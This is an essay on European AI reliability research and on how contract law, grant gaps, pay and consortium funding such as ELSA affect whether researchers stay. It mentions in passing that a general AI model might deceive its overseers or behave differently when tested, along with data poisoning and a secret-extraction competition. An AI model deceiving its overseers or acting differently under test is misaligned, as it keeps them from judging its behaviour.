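# Keeping AI Reliability Researchers in Europe: Funding People Rather Than Projects

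## What AI reliability research is and where Europe's specialists work

AI reliability research is the study of whether AI systems behave as intended. It includes formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a stated specification; AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misbehaviour or misuse; and AI security research, which aims to protect AI systems from attackers who try to manipulate, steal or misuse them. Europe (the EU, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the other countries tied to EU research programmes) has specialists in all of these fields. They are spread across many institutions and national systems, and many are paid from grants that end after a few years. Whether they stay in Europe depends partly on whether their funding is tied to a described project, awarded for their own record and promise, or drawn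 from a lasting budget.

### One braking system, seen from each field

In a car that brakes by itself, a camera films the road and a neural network calculates from each image how hard to brake. The car then either slows down or fails to.

A specialist in verification wants a proof that the car never ends up in a dangerous state. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, set the problem up as follows. At step $k$ the car is in some state $x_k$, which includes the distance to the car ahead. The camera $P$ turns that state and the surroundings $e_k$ (weather, other traffic) into an image, the controller $C$ turns the image into a command, and the physics of the car $D$ gives the next state:

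$$x_{k+1} = D(x_k, C(P(x_k, e_k)))$$

The prover then computes the set $R$ of all states the car could reach within some time limit, from any permitted starting point and in any permitted surroundings. If $U$ is the set of unsafe states, the proof succeeds when $R \cap U = \emptyset$, meaning that no reachable state is unsafe.

The camera is the difficulty, because nobody can define mathematically the set of all real images that show a car five metres ahead. Cai and colleagues replaced it with an image generator, a second neural network that draws the view from a given state, and reasoned about every image this generator can produce. An earlier method of this kind could not prove any state of the braking system safe; their improvements made the analysis workable. They concede that a result about the generator guarantees nothing about a real road. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025)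 explains that this limit applies to formal methods in general. Testing checks particular scenarios, while a proof covers every case within a model, but how far the proof applies to the real system depends on how accurate the model is.

A safety tester examines what the model leaves out, such as how the car behaves in fog or behind a trailer whose shape is new to the network, whether the driver comes to trust the brake too much, and what the manufacturer did about each hazard from the first design onwards. In older industries, the answers go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. A general AI model poses different hazards, since it might deceive its overseers or help somebody make a weapon, but the tester's job is still to identify possible harms before they happen.

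A security researcher assumes an opponent who might put a sticker on the car ahead to make the network overlook it, slip doctored images into the training data, copy the network, or take control of the brakes remotely. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define safety as dealing with unintended harm and security as dealing with deliberate attack. Their example is a self-driving car that is safe in ordinary conditions but still open to remote hacking. Their definition of safety is narrower than the one above, which also covers misuse. The wider definition is common in policy, and the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment from 2025, uses it.

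These research areas overlap in other places too. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, includes proofs that a model withstands hostile inputs under formal verification, although they address a security question.

### How the fields grew apart

Although their questions are closely related, these researchers mostly work separately. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on controlling AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans and carries out actions. They found that formal methods, machine-learning safety and security engineering are separate traditions that "rarely engage with one another".

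Formal methods have more than fifty years of research behind them and have long been used in avionics and medical devices. Their practitioners meet at conferences such as Computer Aided Verification, and in Europe they mostly hold university posts. Lin and colleagues recount that AI safety developed from the mid-2000s out of worries about hypothetical superhuman systems, and only later turned to the faults of existing ones. Its researchers publish at the big machine-learning conferences or online, and many work for charities or AI companies. American philanthropy funds much of the field. Security researchers come from computer security, which has its own conferences and employers who want defences against real attackers.

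*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper from York by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, examined how AI safety researchers had adopted the safety case, which British nuclear engineers have used since 1965. It found that much of the method had been lost, which shows the distance between the two fields. In one published framework, the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them. Other work considered only whether a finished model was fit for release. The paper argues that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because its test flights succeeded. It accepts that frontier AI needs new techniques but holds that the older lessons still apply.

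Nobody seems to have measured how often the three fields collaborate, but there is a good measurement of a neighbouring divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with bias, fairness and accountability. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people on the same side. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from a network of 4,564, the figure rose to 90.7%. If verification, safety and security are connected in a similar way, which is a reasonable assumption, a handful of people account for most of the collaboration between them, and losing a few of those people would reduce it far more than their number suggests.

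### The main European centres

Vienna and Munich are strong in verification. The staff pages of VCLA, the logic and algorithms centre at TU Wien, list full professors of formal methods for cyber-physical systems (machines under software control, such as the braking car) and of computer-aided verification. The Technical University of Munich's publication records include new work by Javier Esparza and a co-author on runtime verification, which checks a system while it runs, for systems that behave partly at random. Manchester also belongs on the list, because two of the four researchers who wrote the review of AI agents work there. The other two work in Greenwich and Budapest.

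Europe's AI safety research tends to cluster in Britain. York has a publicly funded doctoral centre for safe AI systems, where Feakins and colleagues work. London has Google DeepMind and the government's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025). Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) describes this British cluster's growing influence. Other governments have followed. According to CEPA, a policy institute, the EU and France were founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and Germany has since set up its own institute.

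In security, the obvious continental centre is CISPA in Saarbrücken, Germany's national research centre for information security. The British institute also works on security. According to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, the institute studied data poisoning, which means tampering with training data, with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on a supercomputer in Bristol.

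### How many people there are

No headcount of AI reliability researchers by country seems to exist, for Europe or anywhere else. Existing counts measure something narrower or much wider.

The best-known tally of people working on technical AI safety, from September 2025, gives about 620 full-time equivalents at 68 active organisations, up from roughly 300 in a 2022 estimate. Its compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that this measures employment at organisations with an AI safety label, and so misses academics who do the same work without it. He added that his own centre had about 18 technical staff, while the list gave 10. The list also double-counts one group, Apart Research, which appears once with 10 people and again with 40.

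The objection applies strongly to continental Europe. The clear continental cases on the technical list are GoodAI and the ACS research group in Prague and the security company Lakera in Zurich, with 13 people between them. A few small or dispersed groups might be added. TU Wien, the Technical University of Munich and CISPA are absent. The continent has more than the one or two dozen specialists this suggests, because the compiler was counting a largely British and American movement to which most European verification and security researchers do not belong.

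A team that classified every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) found that safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979), with NeurIPS still to come that year. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the team could retrieve, only 150 had a tie to a known safety organisation or funder. So most of the growth comes from people whom a list of safety organisations would miss. The 8.3% share is rough, because a language model sorted the papers by title and abstract and put much of the work on reliability in a separate class. The count also excluded conferences on verification and computer security.

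The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University in Washington provides the closest thing to a breakdown by country. For each country, it counts the papers with at least one author from an organisation there.

| Country | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth over the period | Highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 |
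| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | outside the top ten |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 100 |

ETO points out that the field has no accepted definition and no single journal, so its staff wrote a deliberately very broad definition and trained a model to apply it. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO warns that the results are estimates with some false positives. By this generous measure, 18% of AI safety papers from 2018 to 2023 had an author in Europe, and safety made up about 2% of all AI research.

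Figures for AI staff in general are even larger, but they are a poor guide to the size of this field. Science|Business reports that Germany had more than 17,000 AI researchers and engineers in 2025, 65% more than the year before. It is unclear how many of them could verify a braking controller. Based on a rough staffing estimate, Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

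### Why they are scattered, and what speaks for it

The Technical University of Munich is the only European organisation among ETO's ten most productive. Its 340 articles make up about an eighth of the German total. Carnegie Mellon University, which leads the world list with 646, accounts for only about a twentieth of the American total. American researchers are spread over just as many campuses, but they can move between them without crossing a national border. A researcher who moves from Pittsburgh to Berkeley keeps the same national funders and much the same career ladder, while one who moves from Vienna to Paris may lose both, along with pension rights and the language of teaching.

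Those borders are older than AI, since European universities grew up as national systems, each with its own rules for appointing professors. National research agencies also spend most of their money at home, so every country builds its own groups, often small ones. Researchers within each country are further divided by discipline. A verification group and a security group in the same city may belong to different departments and apply to different funding panels. The European Commission has complained of this for years. In a call for proposals on safe and secure AI, CORDIS's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, it said Europe had many leading centres but described their efforts as "scattered", and asked AI researchers to work with safety engineers and security specialists. The EU has since funded networks to encourage this collaboration.

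There is a case for leaving the specialists where they are. Nobody yet knows which methods will work on the most capable systems, and the approaches fail in different ways. A proof fails when the specification is wrong, a model trained to be safe can still produce something unsafe, and security tests make attacks less likely to succeed but don't guarantee a maximum success rate. Dantas and colleagues conclude that deployed systems will need all of these together. A single laboratory under one director might well fund one approach at the expense of the others. Dispersal also limits the damage when an institution closes. Research continued elsewhere after Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the earliest centres for AI safety, closed in 2024.

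Researchers also need contact with industry. To prove something about a braking system, for example, they need to work with somebody who knows brakes. Robert Bosch, the German car-parts maker, is the only European firm among the ten companies with the most AI safety articles in ETO's data. A verification group in southern Germany can visit its engineers in an afternoon. York's expertise likewise draws on a British tradition of safety regulation in nuclear power and defence. A central laboratory would have to rebuild such ties or do without them.

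This argument is a fair defence of spreading research across many places. It is a much weaker defence of disciplines that ignore each other, because variety helps only if somebody combines the results, and none of the systems that Dantas and colleagues reviewed had done so. The argument also assumes that each place is large enough to last, since a group of three whose grant runs out adds nothing to the variety of methods a year later.

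### Ways to pay a researcher, and what it means to keep one

A project grant pays for a specified piece of work with a fixed end date. Suppose a university wins one to verify braking controllers. It hires two researchers for the length of the grant, and the principal investigator, who leads the group and is responsible for its grants, has to win another grant to keep them. Often a consortium of institutions shares one grant, so each partner gets part of the money and the same end date.

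Funders award person-based grants mainly on a researcher's record and promise, and the researcher may then change the plan. A specialist who makes no progress on proofs about camera images can switch to runtime checks without applying for a new grant. The funding is still temporary, but it usually lasts longer than a project grant.

Core funding is a recurring budget that an institution can use to pay for long-term posts. Reviewers assess the whole institution every few years, and its researchers do not have to apply for their own salaries. Salaried researchers in a government institute or a company do not have to apply either, but their employer sets the subject and can change it when a minister or a board changes priorities.

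Comparing these requires a clear definition of retention. It can mean staying in the subject, staying in public-interest research (at a university, public institute or non-profit body rather than a firm), or staying in Europe. A researcher can easily do one without the others. A verification researcher who leaves TU Wien for a London frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable general AI models) may stay in the subject and certainly stays in Europe, but she leaves public-interest research. If she takes a chair at Berkeley instead, she stays in public-interest research but leaves Europe. If she stays in Vienna and designs accounting software, she counts as retained in migration statistics even though she has left AI reliability research.

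Most of the available data concern only the last of these senses. Interface, a Berlin think tank, tracked the movements of more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals and identified Germany and the Netherlands as Europe's leading hubs. Euronews (2026), reporting on the same study, adds that Paris has growing difficulty keeping its AI professionals. Neither result shows whether a specialist who stayed in Munich still works on reliability, or who employs them.

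## Why specialists leave: short contracts, gaps between grants, pay and computing

Most people who leave public research in Germany leave early. BuWiK (2025), a national report on early-career researchers, was funded by the federal research ministry and traces where doctorate holders work. About 65% worked at universities or public research institutes two years before finishing their doctorates, 48% in the year they finished, 33% a year later and 24% after seven years. By then another 24% worked in hospitals and medical practices. Few future AI researchers train as physicians, and among doctorate holders outside this medical group, just under a third were still in public research.

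Nobody seems to have produced the same series for AI reliability researchers, but the rules on contracts are the same for every subject. Germany, which by ETO's count publishes more on AI safety than any other European country, sets them out in a single law.

### From doctorate to permanent post

A computer science graduate who starts a doctorate in Munich on verifying braking controllers will almost certainly have a temporary contract. In 2022, 99.7% of doctoral researchers under 35 at German universities had one. The legal basis is the Wissenschaftszeitvertragsgesetz (WissZeitVG), a 2007 law that gives universities and research institutes more freedom to hire temporary staff than other employers have. According to taz's 2026 newspaper report *Prekäre Arbeitsbedingungen an Unis*, these institutions may employ a researcher on fixed-term contracts for six years before the doctorate and six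 years after it, on the grounds that she is still qualifying for a later post.

A single contract rarely covers those six years. Doctoral researchers reported an average contract length of 29.6 months in 2019, while BuWiK puts the average time to a doctorate at 5.1 years, so a doctoral researcher can expect two or three contracts before finishing.

After the doctorate, a researcher in Germany can work on fixed-term contracts for another six years, plus any time left over from before it and two years for each child she looks after. Postdocs reported an average contract of 34.3 months in 2019, up from 27.5 in 2016. But an official evaluation in 2022 found that about a third of university contracts ran for less than a year, according to *Geplante Änderungen des Befristungsrechts im Wissenschaftsbereich*, the legal publisher Haufe's guide to the planned reform.

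After six years, the university can no longer justify a temporary contract by her need to qualify. It can give her a permanent post, let her go, or keep her on project money. A separate legal provision allows project contracts if outside funds pay most of her salary, the funder has approved the money for a particular task and period, and she mainly works on that task. This provision has no overall time limit, so a verification specialist can move from one project to the next well into middle age, and many researchers do. Among university researchers with doctorates, 27% of those aged 60 and over still had fixed-term contracts in 2022.

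Public research institutes outside the universities, such as those of the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, use fewer temporary contracts at every stage.

| Researchers on fixed-term contracts, 2022 | Universities (without professors) | Public research institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35, no doctorate yet | 99.7% | 88% |
| Under 40, with doctorate | 90% | 76% |
| Aged 40 to 45, with doctorate | 62% | 45% |

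Leading a group does not bring job security either, because 72% of junior research group leaders at universities were on fixed-term contracts. A leader may need the next grant to keep both her colleagues and her own job.

The usual permanent post is a professorship. German universities received 54,243 applications for professorships in 2022 and made 2,550 appointments, about one for every 21 applications. Citing BuWiK, members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, said in a motion that the average age at a first professorship was above 42, one of the highest in Europe. To decide earlier who gets a permanent post, the federal and state governments agreed in 2016 to pay for 1,000 tenure-track professorships, which become permanent if the holder passes an evaluation. Universities had filled 971 of them by May 2023. These posts help, but they cover every subject, and German universities had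 more than 29,000 other researchers under 40 with doctorates.

Waiting this long also affects life outside work. In 2022, only 6.5% of university staff under 35 on fixed-term contracts had children, compared with 20% of graduates of the same age in the private sector. Among doctorate holders, the difference nearly disappears by age 40, which suggests that people delay having children rather than decide against it. But a researcher who wants children at 32 has a reason to leave that is unrelated to her subject.

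### What the 2026 reform changed

German governments have tried several times to change this. A 2016 amendment tied the length of a contract to its purpose, but a 2022 evaluation found that the improvements had not lasted. The coalition then in power proposed cutting the maximum period of fixed-term employment after the doctorate from six years to four, with two more allowed only if the employer promised a follow-on post, according to ZWM (2026), a centre for science management in Speyer. The cabinet approved a bill in March 2024, but the coalition parties could not agree on when universities had to tell postdocs whether they could stay, and the reform failed. The German Science Council, which advises the federal and state governments, has since called for postdocs to be told no later than two to three years after the doctorate.

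The next government kept the six years. Its first draft, BMFTR's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Befristungsrechts im Wissenschaftsbereich* (2026), published by the research ministry in May, set minimum terms for first contracts of three years before the doctorate and two years after it. It would also have let employers use the provision for project money only after a researcher had used up her qualification years. Until then, even a postdoc on a grant would have had a qualification contract with the two-year minimum, and Haufe notes that employers could not have shortened the contract to match a shorter project. The ministry estimated that this rule would cost universities and institutes about €15 million a year.

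The Bundestag adopted the reform on 12 November 2026. *Befristeter Arbeitsvertrag*, a guide from an advice site, points out that first contracts "should" reach the minimum term, which lets employers justify exceptions. Deutschlandfunk's *Beschluss über Mindestlaufzeit für Verträge von Wissenschaftlern* (2026) reported the minimum terms as an obligation, which is stronger than the law's wording. The law had not yet come into force when the guide was written. The guide also describes a gain for researchers on project money, who will be able to extend their contracts after parental leave.

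The rule about project money appears to have been dropped from the reform. According to Head Topics' *Wissenschaftszeitvertragsgesetz*, an aggregated news report, universities may still sign grant-funded contracts that the minimum terms do not cover, and the overall limit remains twelve years. The report is not an ideal source, but it is consistent with the new parental-leave rule, which lawmakers would hardly have needed if early-career staff no longer had such contracts. If the report is right, the reform helps least the researchers this field depends on, because a postdoc hired for the last fourteen months of a verification project can still get a fourteen-month contract.

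The universities have a case for temporary posts. The German Rectors' Conference (HRK, 2026) argues that the doctorate and the years after it are competitive by nature, and that researchers need this time to move between institutions and develop their own profile. A permanent post filled at 33 is also closed to everyone else for three decades, which is a serious commitment in a field that changes as quickly as AI. A shorter limit on temporary employment would not have created any permanent posts, and might only have sent people away two years earlier.

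Critics answer that a researcher with a doctorate has finished her training, and that other employers don't get twelve years to decide whether to keep someone. The education union GEW wants to abolish the law, and more than 73,000 people have signed a petition for this. The Science Council's position seems the most useful for retention because it concerns when the employer decides. A specialist who learns at 32 that she cannot stay can look for a post at another institute while her results are recent, whereas one who learns at 38 is more likely to leave the field.

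### Earlier permanence

France decides earlier who gets a permanent post. Its universities recruit *maîtres de conférences*, roughly lecturers, and national institutes such as Inria, which specialises in computer science, recruit researchers by open competition, often within a few years of the doctorate. Those recruited become permanent civil servants. Critics of the German system put the share of academics on fixed-term contracts at just under 25% in France and England, compared with about 80% in Germany. The German figure includes doctoral researchers, but it is unclear whether the figure for France and England does, so the true difference may be smaller.

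Among people who gained a doctorate in Germany in 2014, 51% of those whose last contract was temporary had left academia within seven years, compared with 18% of those with a permanent contract. BuWiK still found a difference of 30 percentage points after accounting for other characteristics. Selection must explain part of this, since universities offer permanent posts to people they want to keep, and people who plan to leave do not apply for them. But selection seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

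### When a grant lapses

A researcher can also lose her job because money arrives late. The best evidence for this comes from American medical research. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied the R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An R01 runs for four or five years, after which the principal investigator can apply to renew it.

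Tham and colleagues looked only at grants that the NIH renewed, because laboratories that lost their grants may have been weaker to begin with. For about a fifth of these renewals, the new money started more than 30 days after the old money ended, for reasons such as a late federal budget or a slow review. Half of these gaps lasted 88 days or longer. If staff left the interrupted laboratories, the quality of the project was probably not the reason, since these laboratories had, if anything, published more beforehand than the others.

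The team used payment records from 33 universities to identify everyone the grants had supported, and linked these people to American tax and employment records for 2005 to 2018. It then compared the change in each group:

$$\text{effect} = (Y_{\text{after}} - Y_{\text{before}})_{\text{interrupted}} - (Y_{\text{after}} - Y_{\text{before}})_{\text{continuous}}$$

Here $Y$ is an outcome such as the share of people with no job in the United States. The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the gap, and their records from before the gap support this assumption.

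About 4,200 people worked in 600 laboratories that had a single R01. After a gap in funding, their chance of having no American job rose by 3 percentage points, an increase of about 40%, and the effect lasted at least five years. The rise was 6.1 points for doctoral students and postdocs, while faculty showed no effect. Census records suggest that about half of the people who dropped out of American employment, and 70% of the students and postdocs who did, had left the country. Those who dropped out were also 90% less likely to publish in a given year, so most had not continued their research abroad. Those who stayed in American jobs earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued.

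In the 1,200 laboratories with more than one R01, a funding gap had no measurable effect, presumably because the principal investigator could pay staff from another grant. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, probably because nobody can tell staff, when the money stops, whether the gap will last five weeks or be permanent. One principal investigator described a technician who had already started another job when the renewal came through. Another said that the university had to warn staff six months ahead if their funding was not secure, so some people probably leave laboratories that never have a gap, and the study does not include those losses.

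The total is modest. Tham and colleagues multiplied the 3-point effect by the share of people exposed to a gap and divided by the share who were out of American work at the end of the period:

$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.2}{0.125} = 0.048$$

Funding gaps thus account for about 5% of the cases. Governments could prevent these losses fairly cheaply, but most departures have other causes.

Applying the 3 points to a verification group in Vienna would be a mistake. The study covers medical laboratories whose grants were all eventually renewed, whereas a European project grant often ends for good and the group has to win a different one. That could make the European effect larger. On the other hand, a German fixed-term contract normally runs to its stated date even if the next grant is late, which gives its holder some warning. Emigration also differs, because an American who emigrates leaves a large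 national labour market, while a researcher who moves from Vienna to Munich is still in Europe. AI specialists have better alternatives than the people in the study, who mostly lost income. A specialist in testing language models who leaves during a gap may well earn more, and then has little reason to come back.

The study's general pattern applies to Europe more readily than its exact figure. Temporary staff bore the risk of losing their jobs, while permanent staff were safe, and a second grant protected everyone. Many European groups in this field are small, and a group of three that depends on one consortium grant resembles the laboratories with a single R01 grant. American universities offer bridge funding, but the principal investigators interviewed for the study said it was usually too small to save jobs.

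### Pay and computing

Companies offer security as well as money, so it is hard to tell which draws people away. When doctorate holders changed jobs within German academia in the first two years after their doctorates, only 7.3% of the new contracts were permanent, compared with 74% when they moved to a company. The figures were 12% and 86% in engineering, and 4.6% and 74% in mathematics and the natural sciences. These people finished their doctorates between 2012 and 2016, long before the present competition for AI staff.

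The pay gap is harder to measure. German doctorate holders who graduated in 2013 earned about €71,500 a year on average five years later, almost €20,000 more than graduates without a doctorate, but these figures cover all employers and subjects. There seems to be no systematic comparison of what the same AI reliability specialist would earn in a European public post and in a frontier lab's London or Zurich office. Advertised salaries are an imperfect guide, because a lab's offer may include shares worth anything from nothing to several times the salary, while a public post may come with a better pension. The labs almost certainly pay more, at least for specialists in large language models, but it is not known how large a raise would keep those specialists in public posts.

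Public employers have limited room to raise pay. German universities pay by collective scales. A federal rule, the *Besserstellungsverbot*, also stops many institutes that depend on federal grants from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Members who brought a bill on this to the Deutscher Bundestag argued that the institutes needed a dependable legal framework to compete for skilled staff. The largest research organisations already had an exemption, and an amendment has extended it to non-profit research institutes, according to the press release *Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetz stärkt Fachkräftegewinnung* (2026). An exempt institute may pay more, but it still has to find the money. Government AI institutes have their own pay rules.

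Computing needs vary widely across the field. A researcher proving properties of a small braking controller can do much of the work on a university's own machines. Studying whether a large language model behaves differently when it is being tested requires running the model thousands of times and perhaps retraining it, which takes far more hardware than most departments own. Public supercomputers such as Bristol's help, but researchers usually have to apply for time on them, and the allocation ends, so a group without its own computing has to worry about renewing its computing time as well as its funding.

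More hardware would not solve the whole problem, because the most capable models belong to companies. University teams can study models whose developers have released the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and much good research uses them. But they cannot retrain or take apart a model that a company keeps private. A specialist who wants to study those private models would still have a reason to join a frontier lab even if her university could match its salary.

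### Where they go, and whether it is a loss

Seven years after the doctorate, 48% of German doctorate holders work in the private sector. BuWiK treats this as normal, since German companies need far more highly trained people than universities do, and many doctoral students never planned an academic career. The figure is of limited use for AI reliability because it does not distinguish between a car-parts maker, a frontier lab and an accounting software firm. It also rests on German employment records, in which emigrants are hard to follow. Interface's data cover more than one country but do not distinguish between these kinds of employer either. No dataset seems to follow people with European AI doctorates by employer, subject and country together.

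People who study AI risk disagree about whether a move to a frontier lab counts as a loss. Suppose a postdoc who tests language models in Berlin accepts an offer from a lab in London. One view is that she is still working on the same problem, with better means to solve it. She no longer writes grant applications, and she can work on the newest models before their release, with engineers to help her. If she finds a fault, the company can correct it before millions of people use the system. In Berlin she might have published the same finding a year later, about a model that nobody used any more.

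When a researcher leaves for an AI lab, some see a loss to independent research. Her employer now decides what she works on and whether she may publish, and it has a commercial interest in the answers. Governments and courts that want to check a lab's claims need competent people whom the lab does not pay, and her move leaves them with one fewer. She also stops supervising doctoral students. The loss is larger if she was one of the few people who connect the separate fields.

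How much is gained or lost when a specialist moves to a frontier lab depends largely on her field. Someone who verifies braking systems or medical devices would probably have to change subject. Someone who tests language models may do that work best at the lab, but she would be poorly placed to judge the lab itself. The effect also depends on whom the lab would have hired otherwise. If it had an equally good candidate, her move adds little there and removes a specialist from public research, but if it had none, the lab may gain considerably. On balance, the case for keeping people in public posts is strongest for evaluation, because an evaluation loses much of its value when the developer employs the evaluator. The case is weaker for work on making models safer, which companies can use at once.

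EU policy on research careers mostly encourages such moves. The European Research Executive Agency's *The EU backs 10 new projects to support research careers* (September 2025) announced €19 million for ten projects, chosen from 49 proposals, to improve conditions for early-career researchers. DeepTechSeeds plans to train hundreds of researchers and connect them with companies through an online platform. NextTechTalents prepares researchers to move in and out of academia. SECURE2 tests recommendations on career progression at universities and funding bodies, and BREATH brings together employers of health researchers in Catalonia, Flanders and Lithuania.

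These are themselves project grants, averaging €1.9 million, and they pay for training, mentoring and advice to personnel departments rather than for lasting research posts. They may well help people find good jobs in Europe. But a project that makes it easier to join a company could keep researchers in Europe while drawing them away from public-interest research, and it is too early to know who stayed. The European Commission has cited application numbers for its Choose Europe campaign to attract researchers, but as Tech.eu pointed out, these show interest rather than retention.

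### How much longer funding could change

Longer funding can keep more researchers employed by reducing the number of renewals they need. Suppose 100 researchers have three-year contracts, each with a 0.7 probability of renewal. To stay through year nine, a researcher needs renewals at the end of years three and six, so $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ of the group, or 49 people, would remain. If the same researchers started with seven-year awards renewed at the same rate, each would need only one renewal, and 70 would remain.

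People also leave for other reasons, such as pay, computing, family or a dislike of the work. If a share $q$ of them leaves each year, the proportion still employed through year nine is

$$S = r^k (1-q)^9$$

where $r$ is the chance of renewal and $k$ the number of renewals needed. With $q = 0.05$ the figures fall to about 31 and 44.

| Still employed through year nine, of 100 | No other departures | 5% leave each year | 10% leave each year |
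|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year contracts | 49 | 31 | 19 |
| Seven-year award | 70 | 44 | 27 |
| Permanent post | 100 | 63 | 39 |

These rates are all assumptions chosen to illustrate the mechanism. Longer funding addresses only one cause of leaving, the need for renewal. Even with permanent posts, 37 of 100 people would leave within nine years if 5% left each year. If better offers from companies raised that rate to 10%, the seven-year award would keep 27 people, fewer than the three-year contracts keep at 5%.

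In practice, the rates would change with the length of the award. A funder that commits for seven years may be stricter about renewal. A researcher with five secure years ahead of her may ignore an offer that she would have accepted six months before the end of a contract, which would lower $q$ and make the long award look better than it does here. The result also depends on the choice of year nine. Without other departures, 24 people on three-year contracts would remain at the end of year fourteen, while 70 would still remain on seven-year awards. Some of those who miss a renewal will find a post elsewhere in the subject, so the calculation overstates the loss to AI reliability research. It also leaves out the disadvantage to newcomers, who cannot take a post that somebody else holds for seven years.

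A funder that cannot offer seven-year awards could also have 70 people left at year nine by raising the renewal rate on its three-year contracts from 70% to 84%.

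## Time-limited programmes: ELSA, Confiance.ai and Safeguarded AI

The 70% renewal rate in that calculation is too high for many project grants, because the usual EU grant has no renewal. When a grant under Horizon Europe (the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027) ends, the partners have to bid for a new one. The grant for ELSA, an EU network on secure and safe AI, ended in August 2026. Funding for the French programme Confiance.ai had ended earlier. The funder of Safeguarded AI, a British programme, changed the plan while teams were still preparing their bids.

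### How a consortium grant works

The European Commission first publishes a call describing a problem, the topics that bids must cover and the money available. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists technical robustness, privacy-preserving techniques and human oversight among the topics of the 2021 call that led to ELSA. The Commission also wanted a shared research agenda, tests on realistic applications, links with start-ups, and technology that worked at least in the laboratory by the end of the project. It called the intended result a "virtual centre of excellence", meaning a centre spread over its members' own sites.

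A bid needs at least three independent organisations, each in a different EU member state or country associated with the programme, and at least one must be in a member state. Most consortia are much larger. One partner acts as coordinator, receives the money from the Commission and passes on each partner's share. The partners divide the project into work packages, each with a leader, a list of results and deadlines. Each partner hires its own staff, so a postdoc in Genoa and a postdoc in Saarbrücken on the same work package have different employers, pay scales and contract laws.

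Under the programme's rules, the Commission has five months after the application deadline to tell applicants the result, and three more to sign the grant agreement. The first payment is an advance, normally paid within weeks of signature or shortly before the start date. Later payments depend on progress reports. Salaries for work after the end date do not count as project costs, so a university must use other funds to keep a researcher for even another month.

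### What ELSA's ten million euros paid for

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, started on 1 September 2022 with 26 founding members and CISPA as coordinator. Its three research work packages followed the three topics in the call almost word for word. A fourth work package tested methods on six applications, including health, robotics and autonomous driving, and the rest covered publicity, start-ups and management.

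The EU contributed about €7.5 million to ELSA, and Britain and Switzerland, which did not belong to Horizon Europe at the time, added €2.5 million, according to Theobald's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center*. *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, an entry in Finland's national research portal, Research.fi, lists the EU funding for each partner.

| Recipients | Number | EU money | Share of EU grant |
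|---|---|---|---|
| CISPA | 1 | €3.43 million | 46% |
| Other universities and research institutes | 13 | €3.26 million | 44% |
| Companies | 5 | €0.74 million | 10% |
| British and Swiss partners | 7 | none | – |

CISPA's share may include money it passed on to others. ELSA gave twelve start-ups and small firms €60,000 each, the most the call allowed per recipient, and also paid for researchers' travel.

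Half of the other 18 recipients got less than about €213,000. Horizon Europe covers overheads by adding 25% to most direct costs, so a grant of that size leaves about €171,000 for the work, or €57,000 a year over the original three years. A full-time postdoc in Germany or Sweden probably costs more than that. Lancaster led the work on human oversight with British money. Lancaster University's *ELSA* lists a team of a professor, an administrator and one senior research associate with ELSA in the job title.

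A rough estimate for the whole network points the same way. If a researcher costs €75,000 a year, and all €10 million went on salaries and overheads, ELSA could employ

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{1.25 \times 75{,}000 \times 3} \approx 36$$

people for three years. The €75,000 is an assumption, and salaries in Italy, where many of the partners are, would stretch further. Still, a network with 26 famous names on its website probably paid for a few dozen full-time researchers.

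Its output was large for that number. CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, the network's first progress report, counts more than 120 papers by February 2024. Engel (2025), in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*, reports that more than 220 papers had acknowledged ELSA by June 2025. One of them describes a competition in which some teams gave a language model a secret to protect and others tried to make the model reveal it. Angelov (2026), in *ELSA*, also lists more than 60 pieces of software, a public platform for comparing methods, and advice to the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models. Angelov leads one of the work packages, so he is not a neutral judge. The paper count is also a poor measure of what the grant added, since a professor with a permanent post can acknowledge ELSA in a paper she would have written anyway.

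It is harder to judge whether ELSA achieved the Commission's stated aim of overcoming fragmentation. Its partners wrote papers together, held summer schools and paid for visits between laboratories, but many of them already knew each other through ELLIS, the European network of machine-learning researchers, founded in 2018, on which ELSA built. No one seems to have compared how often they worked together before and after ELSA began. ELSA also gave priority to machine learning, especially deep learning, and its founding members did not include TU Wien or the Technical University of Munich, which both have strong verification groups. The network probably did more to bring together researchers from different cities than researchers from the separate fields.

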